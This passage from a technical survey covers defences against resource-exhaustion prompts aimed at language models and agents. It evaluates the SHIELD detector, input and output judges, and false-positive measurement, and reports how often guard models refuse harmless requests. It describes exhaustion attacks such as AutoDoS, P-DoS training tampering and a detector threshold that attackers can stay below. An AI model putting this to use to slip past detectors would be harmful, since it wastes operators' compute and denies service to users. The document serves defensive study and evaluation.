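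They also asked each model ten times and kept the verdict only if all the definite answers agreed. This greatly improved weaker models' results under the competition's scoring, which subtracts 16 or 32 points for a wrong verdict and nothing for "unknown". Qwen3-32B went from 225 points to 2,895. GPT-5 reached 3,520, which would have put it second among the competition's specialised tools. A judge could use the same method to return "unclear" when its answers conflict, but each request would take ten model calls instead of one.

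*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes a smaller test of whether models can tell if a program ends. CWM, short for Code World Model, is an open model trained partly on records of programs as they run. The team translated C programs, some from the same competition, into 230 Python programs, half of which end. If a model answered that a program doesn't end, it had to name an input on which the program ran for more than five seconds.

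| How the model answered | CWM | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| directly | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| after a prompt to think step by step | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| in its full reasoning mode | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Always answering "it ends" would score 0.5, so the direct answers look worse than guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair, because correctly guessing that a program runs forever earns nothing without a suitable input. But the jump to 0.94 is too large for this scoring rule to explain. The jump suggests that a judge should reason about the repetitions before giving a verdict, as the procedure above requires.

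All of this concerns code, where every loop is explicit and instructions have exact meanings. In a plain-language request, the repetition may be only implied, the agent can interpret the request in several ways, and the outcome may depend on websites that change from day to day. Requests are easier in that they tend to be short, whereas half of the competition programs were longer than about 6,000 tokens, and scores fell as length increased. GPT-5 made almost no errors on ordinary loops, and most of its mistakes were on programs that run several threads at once. A request that sets several agents working in parallel may be hard for a judge for similar reasons, though nobody appears to have tested this.

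### Evidence from plain language

A request that doesn't say when to stop is missing information, and researchers have studied how models handle missing information in ordinary questions. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took mathematics questions that had exactly one valid answer and removed a fact needed to reach it. A runner's weekly distance, for example, can't be worked out without the length of each run. They checked the altered questions by hand and threw out any that were still solvable.

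On 582 questions made by removing a needed fact from school problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on the originals. GPT-4o used about 200 tokens on both versions. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the missing fact, only 16.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models often identified the gap early but didn't commit to that conclusion, and instead reread the question and guessed what the user meant.

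This seems to conflict with the result from code, where reasoning made the models accurate. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the two results by measuring separately how often a model notices that information is missing and how often it then declines to answer. The paper compares two open models in three conditions: unchanged, prompted to check first that all the necessary information was there, and trained to give an explicit verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before starting on a solution.

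| Model | Condition | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Declined an answerable question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | prompted | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B) | trained | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking (30B) | unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking (30B) | prompted | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
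| Qwen3-Thinking (30B) | trained | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

The prompt alone closed most of the gap between how often the models noticed that a question was unanswerable and how often they declined to answer it. It also cut the average reply to an unanswerable question from 2,606 tokens to 715 on the DeepSeek model and from 2,839 to 960 on Qwen. So reasoning seems to help when the model has one definite question to settle before it does anything else. An input judge works this way by design, because it never attempts the task and outputs only a verdict.

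The prompted models were weaker at noticing gaps, missing 44% and 27% of them. If missing exits are about as hard to spot as missing facts, a judge built on a model of this size, with a good prompt but no training, would let many of them through. Larger models may do better, and so may a judge that has to fill in a field marked "exit if impossible", because that is more specific than looking for "all the necessary information". Training raised detection sharply in one model and hardly at all in the other, and both models rejected more answerable questions after training.

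Telling a model to check for errors doesn't always keep its replies short. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested how models handle questions built on false premises. It found that o3-mini's replies to flawed problems were 3.9 times as long as its replies to sound ones, and still 3.1 times as long when the prompt included an instruction to check the premises. A reasoning model used as a judge therefore needs its own token limit.

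An operator with access to a model's internals may not need generated reasoning. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags conversation turns where the user has left something out. The classifier was far more precise than chance, and the system using it completed nearly as many tasks as one given the correct labels. The paper doesn't cover missing limits, and it warns that different kinds of missing information may not leave the same trace inside a model.

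Studies of agent failures come closer to the subject, but they analyse runs rather than requests. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agents working in teams. They put 12.4% of the failures under "unaware of termination conditions", meaning that an agent didn't recognise that the task was complete. A language model doing the same sorting agreed well with human experts, with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a similar category, "termination miss", and another for agents that stop too early.

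These results show that a language model can recognise a failure to stop when it has the whole record of the run, but a judge at the input has only the request. The 12.4% also doesn't measure the share of requests without a stopping criterion, because an agent can overlook a clear one. An agent could overlook the limit in request B too, because "stop after five searches" is only an instruction to the model, and enforcing it requires a budget cap.

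As of October 2026, no published test seems to score judges on spotting missing stopping criteria in plain-language requests. An operator can build a small one with the method Fan and colleagues used for missing facts. The operator would take a few hundred real requests that contain a limit, delete the limit from a copy of each, and have someone check that the copy doesn't imply a limit otherwise. The judge gets a pair right only if it passes the original and reports a missing limit in the copy, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores zero. Topic and vocabulary are almost identical within a pair, so the judge can't rely on them to tell the two requests apart. In some pairs, the copy should keep the limit but apply it to the wrong repetition, as in the request about archives, to catch a judge that only looks for a number.

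## Building a detector around a judge, and the results reported

A judge that asks good questions still needs a system around it. Someone has to choose the model, write its instructions, decide which requests it reads and turn its answer into a verdict. SHIELD, the detector that Sivaroopan and colleagues built, shows one way of making these choices. It runs up to three checks on each request:

1. A similarity search compares the request with a database of known exhaustion prompts.
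2. A substring match looks for stored fragments of those prompts inside the request.
3. A judge reads the request. The judge is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters.

SHIELD rejects the request as soon as one check flags it, so the target model receives only requests that pass all three.

### A general model or a trained one

SHIELD uses its judge without further training, so an operator can swap in another model, including one available only through a provider, and change the detector's behaviour by rewriting the judge's instructions. A small classifier trained on labelled prompts would answer faster, but it may do badly on new kinds of attack because it learns from past ones.

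Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, studied this choice for jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and for prompt injections, which slip an attacker's instructions into its input. They report that small classifiers perform poorly when attacks change, while the most capable judges are too slow or costly for live traffic. A light general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, worked well as a live judge, and combining several judges helped only modestly. The finding about speed should carry over to exhaustion prompts, but the finding about accuracy may not, because a jailbreak usually asks for something the model shouldn't provide, whereas request A asks for a certificate.

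Judges trained to detect unsafe content may be a poor fit for the same reason. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a study of attacks that inflate an agent's chains of tool calls, applied safety judges to the full record of each run and asked for a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. These attacks cause economic harm but leave the agent's answers correct, so a model trained to spot toxic text is unlikely to call the runs unsafe.

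An operator who runs the target model can also train a predictor on its internal state. Liu and colleagues trained a small network that reads this state after the model has processed a prompt but before it generates anything, and predicts the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Given two prompts, the network correctly predicted which would produce more reasoning about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be accurate enough for ordering a queue, but it would be too inaccurate for blocking requests.

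### Instructions alone or with examples

A judge can work from instructions alone, or it can also read examples of known exhaustion prompts. SHIELD retrieves examples for each request. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a request with list a and a stored prompt with list b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. SHIELD blocks the request if its similarity to any stored prompt exceeds 0.6. Otherwise, it gives the judge the closest stored prompts as reference material.

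Sivaroopan and colleagues use a combinatorics question that asks for a "detailed solution" to illustrate how examples help a judge. A judge without examples labelled it malicious, while SHIELD's judge, which could compare it with real exhaustion prompts, labelled it benign. One question isn't enough to establish how often examples help, but it is plausible that such comparisons can prevent false alarms.

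### Searching for better instructions

The team's first, handwritten instruction for EOGen told the judge to flag any prompt containing meaningless phrases. They then automated the writing:

1. A second model, the optimiser, reads some labelled prompts and writes a set of candidate instructions.
2. The judge applies each candidate to a validation set, and the resulting F1 becomes the candidate's score.
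3. The software draws some candidates at random, with chances proportional to their scores.
4. The optimiser reads the drawn candidates and their scores, and writes new ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scores stop improving or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

If three candidates score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their chances of being picked in a single draw are 50%, 33% and 17%. Weak candidates sometimes get picked, which keeps the search from settling too early on one phrasing.

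On EOGen, the search raised F1 by about 30 points. A judge's poor result may therefore be due more to its instructions than to the model.

But the search keeps whatever separates the two groups in the validation set, whether or not it relates to resource use. The winning instruction for EOGen names the target model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and directs the judge to the prompt's length and unusual phrasing. The winning instruction for AutoDoS flags prompts that ask for many responses ("e.g., 7 or more") and emphasise detailed explanations or examples.

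That describes AutoDoS well, but it also fits a teacher's request for ten quiz questions with worked answers, which needs about 800 tokens at 80 tokens an answer. The judge that wrongly flagged the combinatorics question had a very similar instruction, so the wording may have partly caused that false alarm.

The AutoDoS instruction doesn't direct the judge to check whether a request specifies when to stop. Requests A, C and D would all pass, because none of them calls for seven responses. An operator could run the same search on the paired requests described earlier, with and without a limit. Instructions that make the judge check for limits would then score higher.

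### Cheap checks before the judge

The similarity search takes 97 milliseconds, the substring match 63 and the judge 1,600. Sivaroopan and colleagues say that running the checks in this order reduces latency, which is true for blocked prompts. A prompt caught by one of the first two checks takes at most 160 milliseconds, compared with 1,760 for one that reaches the judge.

However, the cheap checks can only reject requests, so every legitimate request that SHIELD accepts goes through all three and takes 1,760 milliseconds. If the similarity search blocks a share p of all traffic and everything else reaches the judge, the average delay is:

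97 × p + 1,760 × (1 − p) milliseconds

This is lower than the judge's own 1,600 only if p is above about 9.6%. When p is 1%, the average is 1,743. The cascade therefore saves time during a flood of known prompts but adds a little time on an ordinary day. Even then, the similarity search is useful because it supplies the judge's examples.

To speed up legitimate requests, an operator needs a rule that lets some of them skip the judge. A safer rule is to skip it when the settings already limit compute, for example when the model has no tools and can generate at most 500 tokens, including reasoning. Short length is a bad rule, because a 60-token puzzle can take a lot of compute to answer.

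The substring match helps with a weakness in the similarity search. When a short meaningless fragment is inside a long ordinary request, the embedding mostly reflects the ordinary text, and the similarity score stays low. The substring match can still find the fragment, but SHIELD only tries fragments from the stored prompts that the similarity search ranked closest. As the database grows, the prompt containing the matching fragment may no longer be in that group. Matching against every stored fragment would avoid this, and ordinary software can do it quickly for thousands of short strings.

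Perplexity might serve as another check that needs little compute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, a defence that combines request scheduling with early stopping, measured perplexities of 3.4 to 3.6 for AutoDoS prompts and 11.6 to 15.6 for normal requests. A filter could flag unusually predictable text, the reverse of what perplexity filters usually do. It would probably also flag many legitimate requests that users wrote with a language model's help.

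### A one-word verdict or a score

SHIELD's judge outputs only "malicious" or "benign", so the operator can't make it stricter or more lenient without changing its instructions. A threshold on a score is easier to adjust. The GPT-4o judge that Liu and colleagues tested, for instance, returns a confidence between 0 and 1 with its label.

An operator should test a model's confidence scores before choosing a threshold, because the scores are not measured probabilities. The test is to collect scores for requests whose resource use is known and check what fraction of those scored above, say, 0.8 used excessive resources.

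The team chose the threshold for SHIELD's similarity search using 100 validation prompts for EOGen on Llama 2. They preferred a cautious value that blocked no legitimate prompts in the set over the value with the highest F1. This is sensible, but the sample is small. Even if all 100 prompts had been legitimate, zero errors would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%. A threshold chosen for EOGen may also be wrong for fluent prompts like those from AutoDoS.

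### Repair after a miss

If an exhaustion prompt gets past all three checks and the target model generates far too much text, SHIELD starts a repair. An agent compares the prompt with stored descriptions of known attack types. It then runs parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the target model to find the smallest part that still causes the long output. In one published trace, a 4,096-token reply confirmed the agent's hypothesis.

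The agent then stores the fragment, and the substring match can catch it next time. If the attack type is new, the agent also writes a description of how the attack works, which triggers another search for judge instructions.

The repair lets SHIELD learn from a single failure without retraining a model. But the main evidence of an attack is long output, which legitimate requests for long documents also produce. If the agent stores such a request, the similarity search may start blocking others like it. A person should review new entries, at least when the stored text is fluent.

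The database also grows with every repair, which slows retrieval. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest leaving out new prompts that closely resemble stored ones, but they haven't built this.

### The reported scores

The team compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter and a judge without retrieved examples. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, with Llama 2 as the target model.

| Attack | Type of text | Perplexity filter | Plain judge | SHIELD |
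| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDoS | fluent | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| GCG-DoS | meaningless | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| EOGen | mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
| RL-GOAL | meaningless | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

The perplexity filter's F1 is 0.45 points higher than SHIELD's on EOGen, although the paper's text describes SHIELD's as consistently the highest. That gap is too small to matter much. More importantly, a simple statistical filter comes within four points of SHIELD on all three attacks that contain meaningless text, so an operator worried only about those attacks gains little from a judge.

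On AutoDoS, the plain judge's F1 score is 51 points higher than the perplexity filter's, and SHIELD adds another 12. F1 doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, though an operator would react very differently to each. The plain judge's score of 87.57 could mean that it missed 22% of the attacks and raised no false alarms or, if the test had equal numbers of attacks and legitimate requests, that it caught every attack but flagged 28% of the legitimate requests.

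SHIELD also scored highly with a range of other target models. Its three checks examine the request and not the target model's behaviour, so stable scores across targets are less impressive than they sound and don't show that it can handle a new kind of attack.

### Other detectors

*PD3F* tests a plain input judge based on the same earlier design as the one in SHIELD's comparison. With three open models, the judge caught 100% of AutoDoS and GCG-DoS prompts and handled all the normal requests correctly. It caught none of the prompts from P-DoS, an attack that tampers with the target model's training so that an ordinary-looking request triggers a very long reply.

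A judge applied to the target model's output had nearly the opposite results, detecting every P-DoS case but at most half of the AutoDoS cases. The two judges therefore complement each other, but the output judge can be used only after the model has generated some text.

| Detector | What it reads | When it answers | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHIELD | the request and similar stored prompts | before generation | F1 of 95 to 100 on four attacks |
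| Plain input judge in *PD3F* | the request | before generation | 100% of AutoDoS and GCG-DoS, 0% of P-DoS |
| Plain output judge in *PD3F* | the reply | after generation | 0% to 50% of AutoDoS, 100% of GCG-DoS and P-DoS |
| *PD3F*'s own detector | running time, processor load, memory, and input and output length | after generation | average F1 of 97 to 99 on three attacks |
| Liu and colleagues' predictor | the target model's internal state | before generation | 71% of pairs in the right order |

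The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes RecurrentDetector, which looks for repeating patterns in a model's internal activations and stops the model when it is caught in a loop. Like *PD3F*'s own detector, RecurrentDetector can't prevent the computation that takes place before detection.

These results are hard to compare because the survey found no standard way of evaluating such defences. For example, the plain judge's perfect score on AutoDoS in *PD3F* seems to conflict with its F1 of 87.57 in SHIELD's test. The judge models or instructions may have differed, or the lower figure may come mostly from false alarms. The percentages in *PD3F* are also round numbers, which suggests that each is based on few prompts.

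### Recognising known attacks or judging new ones

Before the test, Sivaroopan and colleagues put 15 randomly chosen prompts from each attack into SHIELD's database. They also optimised the judge's instructions on some of these attacks. SHIELD's scores therefore measure how well it detects further prompts from four attacks it already has examples of. This is a reasonable way to test defence against repeated attacks, but it does not show how well SHIELD would detect a fifth kind. Two of the four attacks, EOGen and RL-GOAL, come from Manu and colleagues, many of whom also worked on SHIELD.

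The paper's case study is discouraging. It starts with a version of SHIELD that knows only two attacks, both made of meaningless text. The first AutoDoS-style request passes the similarity search and the substring match, and the judge labels it benign. SHIELD catches a reworded version only after the repair has stored the first prompt and rewritten the instructions. The case study is an illustration, so it can't provide a miss rate, but it shows what the designers expect to happen.

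The plain judges, however, caught most or all of the AutoDoS prompts without stored examples, so a language model can sometimes recognise an excessive request from a general description. Prompt length may explain some of this success. AutoDoS prompts can run to thousands of tokens, while the legitimate requests in SHIELD's test came from benchmarks made up mostly of short questions. If SHIELD's AutoDoS prompts were similarly long, a rule that flagged long inputs might have scored almost as well.

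A fairer test would leave one attack out of the database and the instruction search, then measure recall on that attack alone. Some of the legitimate requests should be as long and detailed as the attacks. If recall stayed high and false alarms stayed rare, the judge would be doing more than matching a familiar format.

For now, SHIELD's results mostly show that it recognises known attacks and close variants. They don't show that it can judge intent, so the teacher who wants ten worked answers could get the same verdict as an attacker. The results also don't cover request A, because all four attacks make a model write a long reply and none keeps an agent searching. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes defences built for agents as largely unexplored.

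Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed latency attacks and defences, including those for image systems, in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. They found that none of the defences they reviewed had been tested against a latency attack redesigned to get around it. In a related test on an image system, attackers who accounted for the defence defeated all twelve input-cleaning methods tried. Language judges may hold up better, but a rule that starts at seven responses has an obvious threshold for attackers to stay below.

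## Measuring false positives on legitimate open-ended work

A judge's measured false positive rate depends heavily on which legitimate requests are in the test. Many legitimate requests have no fixed end or need a very long answer, and a judge can easily mistake these for exhaustion prompts.

### Legitimate requests that resemble exhaustion prompts

| Kind of work | Request without a bound | What it shares with exhaustion prompts | Added bound |
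| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing code | "Run the tests, fix what fails, and repeat until all pass." | no exit if a test can't pass | "Stop after ten rounds." |
| Exhaustive literature search | "Find every trial of this drug, and follow the references until no new trials turn up." | each paper adds more to read | "Stop after 200 papers." |
| Monitoring | "Check this timetable page every ten minutes and tell me when it changes." | may never end | "Stop at 6 p.m. today." |
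| Long report | "Write a staff handbook with a detailed chapter on each of our 14 departments." | many parts, each needing detail | "Keep each chapter under 300 words." |
| Hard mathematics | "Prove this inequality for all positive numbers." | a short request that needs very long reasoning | "If three approaches fail, tell me where each got stuck." |

Medical researchers who review all the evidence on a drug need to ask for every trial, because a missing one can change the conclusion.

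A monitoring request has no natural end, and the number of tokens it uses depends on whether the agent keeps earlier results in its context, which the user never mentions. Checking a page every ten minutes means 144 checks a day. With the same made-up figures as before, a day of monitoring uses 331,200 tokens if each check starts afresh and uses 2,300, but about 10.6 million if the agent keeps the results of every earlier check. A judge can't tell these cases apart unless the operator describes how the agent works.

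Long reports are a particular problem for SHIELD. When Sivaroopan and colleagues optimised its judge's instructions on all the attack types together, the winning version treated requests for "many outputs with detailed explanations" as a sign of an attack, a description that also fits the request for the staff handbook.

### Building matched pairs

The pairs described earlier, with and without a limit, can also show what causes a judge's false alarms, as long as both requests in each pair are legitimate. Suppose an operator runs 200 such pairs through a judge and gets these made-up results:

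| Result | Pairs | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither request flagged | 130 | |
| only the unbounded request flagged | 44 | the missing bound |
| both requests flagged | 20 | the topic, the length or the amount of work |
| only the bounded request flagged | 6 | inconsistent judging, or the wording of the bound |

The judge flags 32% of the unbounded requests and 13% of the bounded ones, so the missing bound adds about 19 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 13 to 25. Reporting only the combined rate for all 400 requests, 22.5%, would hide this difference and the 20 pairs in which the judge flags both versions. Fixing those false positives probably requires changing the judge's instructions.

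*Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of when models should refuse harmful requests, uses 1,539 pairs of requests. In each pair, the model should refuse one request and answer the other. The study reports the refusal rate for each type of request separately, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

Its scoring can also undercount refusals. A second model reports whether each reply is a refusal, and the software counts any report it can't parse as "not a refusal". If an operator scored a judge's verdicts the same way, a judge that often returned the wrong format would appear to raise few false alarms. Counting unreadable verdicts separately avoids this problem.

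The best source of test requests is the service's own logs, if users allow their use. If there are too few logged requests, a language model can write more. *CAPTURE* (2025), a study of prompt-injection detectors, used GPT-4o to write harmless prompts for six domains. Each prompt was set in a realistic context and contained words known to trigger false alarms. For exhaustion prompts, the equivalent words would include "until", "every" and "keep going". Model-written requests are probably tidier than real ones, so they should supplement the logged requests rather than replace them.

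### Labelling requests as "expensive but wanted"

Each test request needs a label, and the most important one is "expensive but wanted". The two parts of this label need different evidence. The operator can check whether a request is expensive by running it under a budget cap and counting the tokens. A borderline case may need more than one run because reply length can vary between runs. Liu and colleagues ran each AIME problem three times per model, and half the gap between the longest and shortest replies averaged 2,130 tokens, or about 18% of the mean reply length.

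Human labellers should decide whether the work is wanted. They should see the request, the size of any attachments, the measured cost and a description of what the service is for, but not the judge's verdict, which could sway them. Besides "expensive but wanted", they need labels for cheap requests, for expensive requests that the operator would not want to pay for, and for cases they can't decide.

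At least two people should label every request independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both choose "wanted" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on 170 of 200 expensive requests, or 85%, and each marks 80% of the 200 as wanted. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. The labellers should discuss some of the disputed requests, rewrite the labelling guide and measure their agreement again on new requests.

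Labelling errors also limit how low a false positive rate the test can measure. If 1% of the requests labelled legitimate are really exhaustion prompts, a perfect judge will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. An operator who wants to measure a rate of 0.1% should therefore have someone recheck every request that the judge flags.

### What the existing test sets contain

Sivaroopan and colleagues took SHIELD's legitimate requests from five public benchmarks:

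- GSM8K has mathematics word problems at primary-school level.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, from several options.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks.
- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

All five consist of self-contained questions that a model can answer in one reply, without searching, waiting or trying again. HumanEval comes closest to request C, but its tasks call for a piece of code without requiring the model to keep repairing it until the tests pass. SHIELD's F1 of 100 on AutoDoS means it raised no false alarms in that test, but the test included none of the open-ended agent work in the table above.

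Liu and colleagues tested their input filter on 100 SimpleQA questions and the 30 problems from AIME 2024, and it flagged none of them. Two details make this result less impressive. The filter combined a perplexity check with a GPT-4o judge, and the team set the perplexity threshold at the highest value found among the SimpleQA questions, so that check could not flag any of them. The judge's instructions also listed "math problems" and "puzzles" as examples of normal requests, which already classified the AIME problems as normal.

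AIME is still the most useful of these sets, because its problems take a lot of compute to answer and people have good reasons to ask them. But it covers only hard mathematics, so a judge that accepts all 30 problems might still flag every monitoring request.

### How often guard models block harmless requests

Researchers have studied false alarms more thoroughly in guard models, which are trained to flag harmful content or prompt injections. The rates below don't carry over to exhaustion prompts, but they show how much a false-alarm rate can depend on the test set.

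Researchers in this field often treat exam-style questions as the easy part of a false-positive test. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measures refusals on seven standard benchmarks, including SimpleQA and four of the five sources that SHIELD uses, and its method refuses almost nothing there. It then reports a separate test on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble dangerous ones, for example by using "kill" about a computer process.

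*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows why the separate test is necessary. It evaluated several defences on LLaDA, an open language model, using 180 randomly chosen prompts from each benchmark. The exam-style questions covered science, mathematics and short programs.

| Defence | Exam-style questions refused | XSTest prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| safety reminder added to the request | 0.93% | 20.56% |
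| learned safety text added to the request | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| classifier reading the model's internal state before it replies | 0.19% | 20.00% |

All three defences raise the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 to 16 points over the undefended model, but an operator who tested only exam-style questions would conclude that they were nearly harmless. A judge for exhaustion prompts could similarly flag legitimate open-ended work by mistake more often than factual questions, though nobody seems to have measured this.

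In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The table also gives each model's average F1 on six other datasets of safe and unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard is the team's own model.

| Guard model | Harmless PHTest prompts blocked | Average F1 on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
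| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma blocks few harmless prompts, but its low F1 suggests that it misses a lot of unsafe text. This trade-off doesn't explain all the differences between models. WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard have almost the same F1, yet WildGuard blocks nearly twice as many harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 2B has a lower F1 than Llama Guard 3 and also blocks more harmless prompts.

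A model's ranking can also change with the test. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that the ShieldGemma family blocked safe content far more often than it missed unsafe content, which is nearly the reverse of the PHTest result. Different content or settings could explain this. An operator therefore can't rely on a published false positive rate, even for the exact model they plan to use.

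Some guard models have lower rates. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 4.80% on XSTest for its detector, Arbiter, which is 12 of the 250 safe prompts. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 prompts (1.4%) from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. With samples of this size, the difference is too small to show that OR-Bench is harder for this model.

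Detectors for prompt injection can also flag harmless text because of a single word. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that two guard models flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore", a common word in injection attacks. The paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing such trigger words. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite raised more false alarms on NotInject sentences with more trigger words, while LLaDA-Guard raised none. An operator could run a similar test with legitimate requests that contain one, two or three phrases such as "keep going" and "leave nothing out".

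### How much a result of zero proves

When a judge raises no false alarms in a test, its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

After no false alarms in n requests, the 95% upper bound f on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n when f is small. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

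| Legitimate requests, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 (AIME 2024) | about 10% |
| 100 (Liu and colleagues' SimpleQA sample) | about 3% |
| 250 (the safe half of XSTest) | about 1.2% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

So a judge that blocks one hard mathematics problem in ten could still get a perfect result on AIME. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if a test produces one false alarm and 6.3/n if it produces two.

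The rule assumes that the requests are independent and randomly sampled from the traffic the operator cares about. Running 30 problems three times each doesn't give 90 independent trials, because a judge that misclassifies a problem once will probably do so again. Several rewordings of the same request aren't independent either. A sample of 3,000 factual questions would tightly bound the false positive rate for factual questions, but it wouldn't give any bound for code repair.

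A reported false-positive rate of zero can also be based on very few safe requests. *IndicGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for Indian languages, reports that the model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts and 58.57% of the unsafe ones, with an overall refusal rate of 58.44%. But only 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe, so a model that refused no safe prompts could refuse at most 44% overall. The three percentages would fit if the evaluation counted 449 prompts as unsafe and only one as safe, and in that case the zero is almost no evidence about false alarms.

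### When exhaustion prompts are rare

In the earlier example, one live request in 100 was an exhaustion prompt. Suppose the share is one in 1,000, so that 100,000 requests include 100 exhaustion prompts. A judge with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 999 legitimate requests, so its precision is 8.7%.

With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, the judge raises about 100 false alarms and its precision is about 49%. In general, if a share p of requests are exhaustion prompts, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate:

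precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When exhaustion prompts are rare, half the alarms are genuine only if f is about as low as p·r. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3/(p·r) legitimate requests with no false alarms, or around 3,150 in the example. None of the tests above used close to that many legitimate open-ended requests, and an operator who is attacked less often would need more.

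An overall rate can also hide a bad result for one group of users. Suppose 5% of legitimate traffic is open-ended work, and the judge wrongly flags a fifth of it but only 0.1% of everything else. The overall false positive rate is only about 1.1%, but more than 90% of the false alarms interrupt people doing open-ended work, who may well be the service's heaviest users. An operator should report a separate rate for each kind of work, then weight the rates by the service's traffic to estimate the total number of false alarms.

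*PGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier built into the target model, separates its tests in a similar way. It measures unnecessary refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench, and tests ordinary traffic on other collections, including real chatbot conversations from WildChat. The difficult requests in XSTest and OR-Bench show where a classifier fails, while ordinary traffic gives a better estimate of how often users will notice those failures.

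Outsiders can also cause false alarms on purpose to deny service to legitimate users.

### How a threshold moves both rates

If a judge returns a score, the operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the judge will then catch fewer exhaustion prompts. The table shows made-up results for one judge on the same 100,000 requests.

| Flag if the score is at least | Recall | False positive rate | Genuine alarms | False alarms | Precision |
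| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 98% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes about 900 false alarms but also loses 15 correct detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed prompt does to the operator compared with a wrong block. The operator would need a better judge to reach 49% precision without losing any recall.

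Combining several checks also affects both rates. Because any of SHIELD's three checks can reject a request, their false alarms add up. If the checks had false positive rates of 0.5%, 0.1% and 1% and erred independently, the whole filter would wrongly reject about 1.6% of legitimate requests.

*Beyond the Prompt* compares this rule with a blend of scores. One classifier reads the model's internal state for the prompt, and another reads its state at the positions where the reply will go. The system blocks a request if:

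λ × (prompt score) + (1 − λ) × (reply score) ≥ τ

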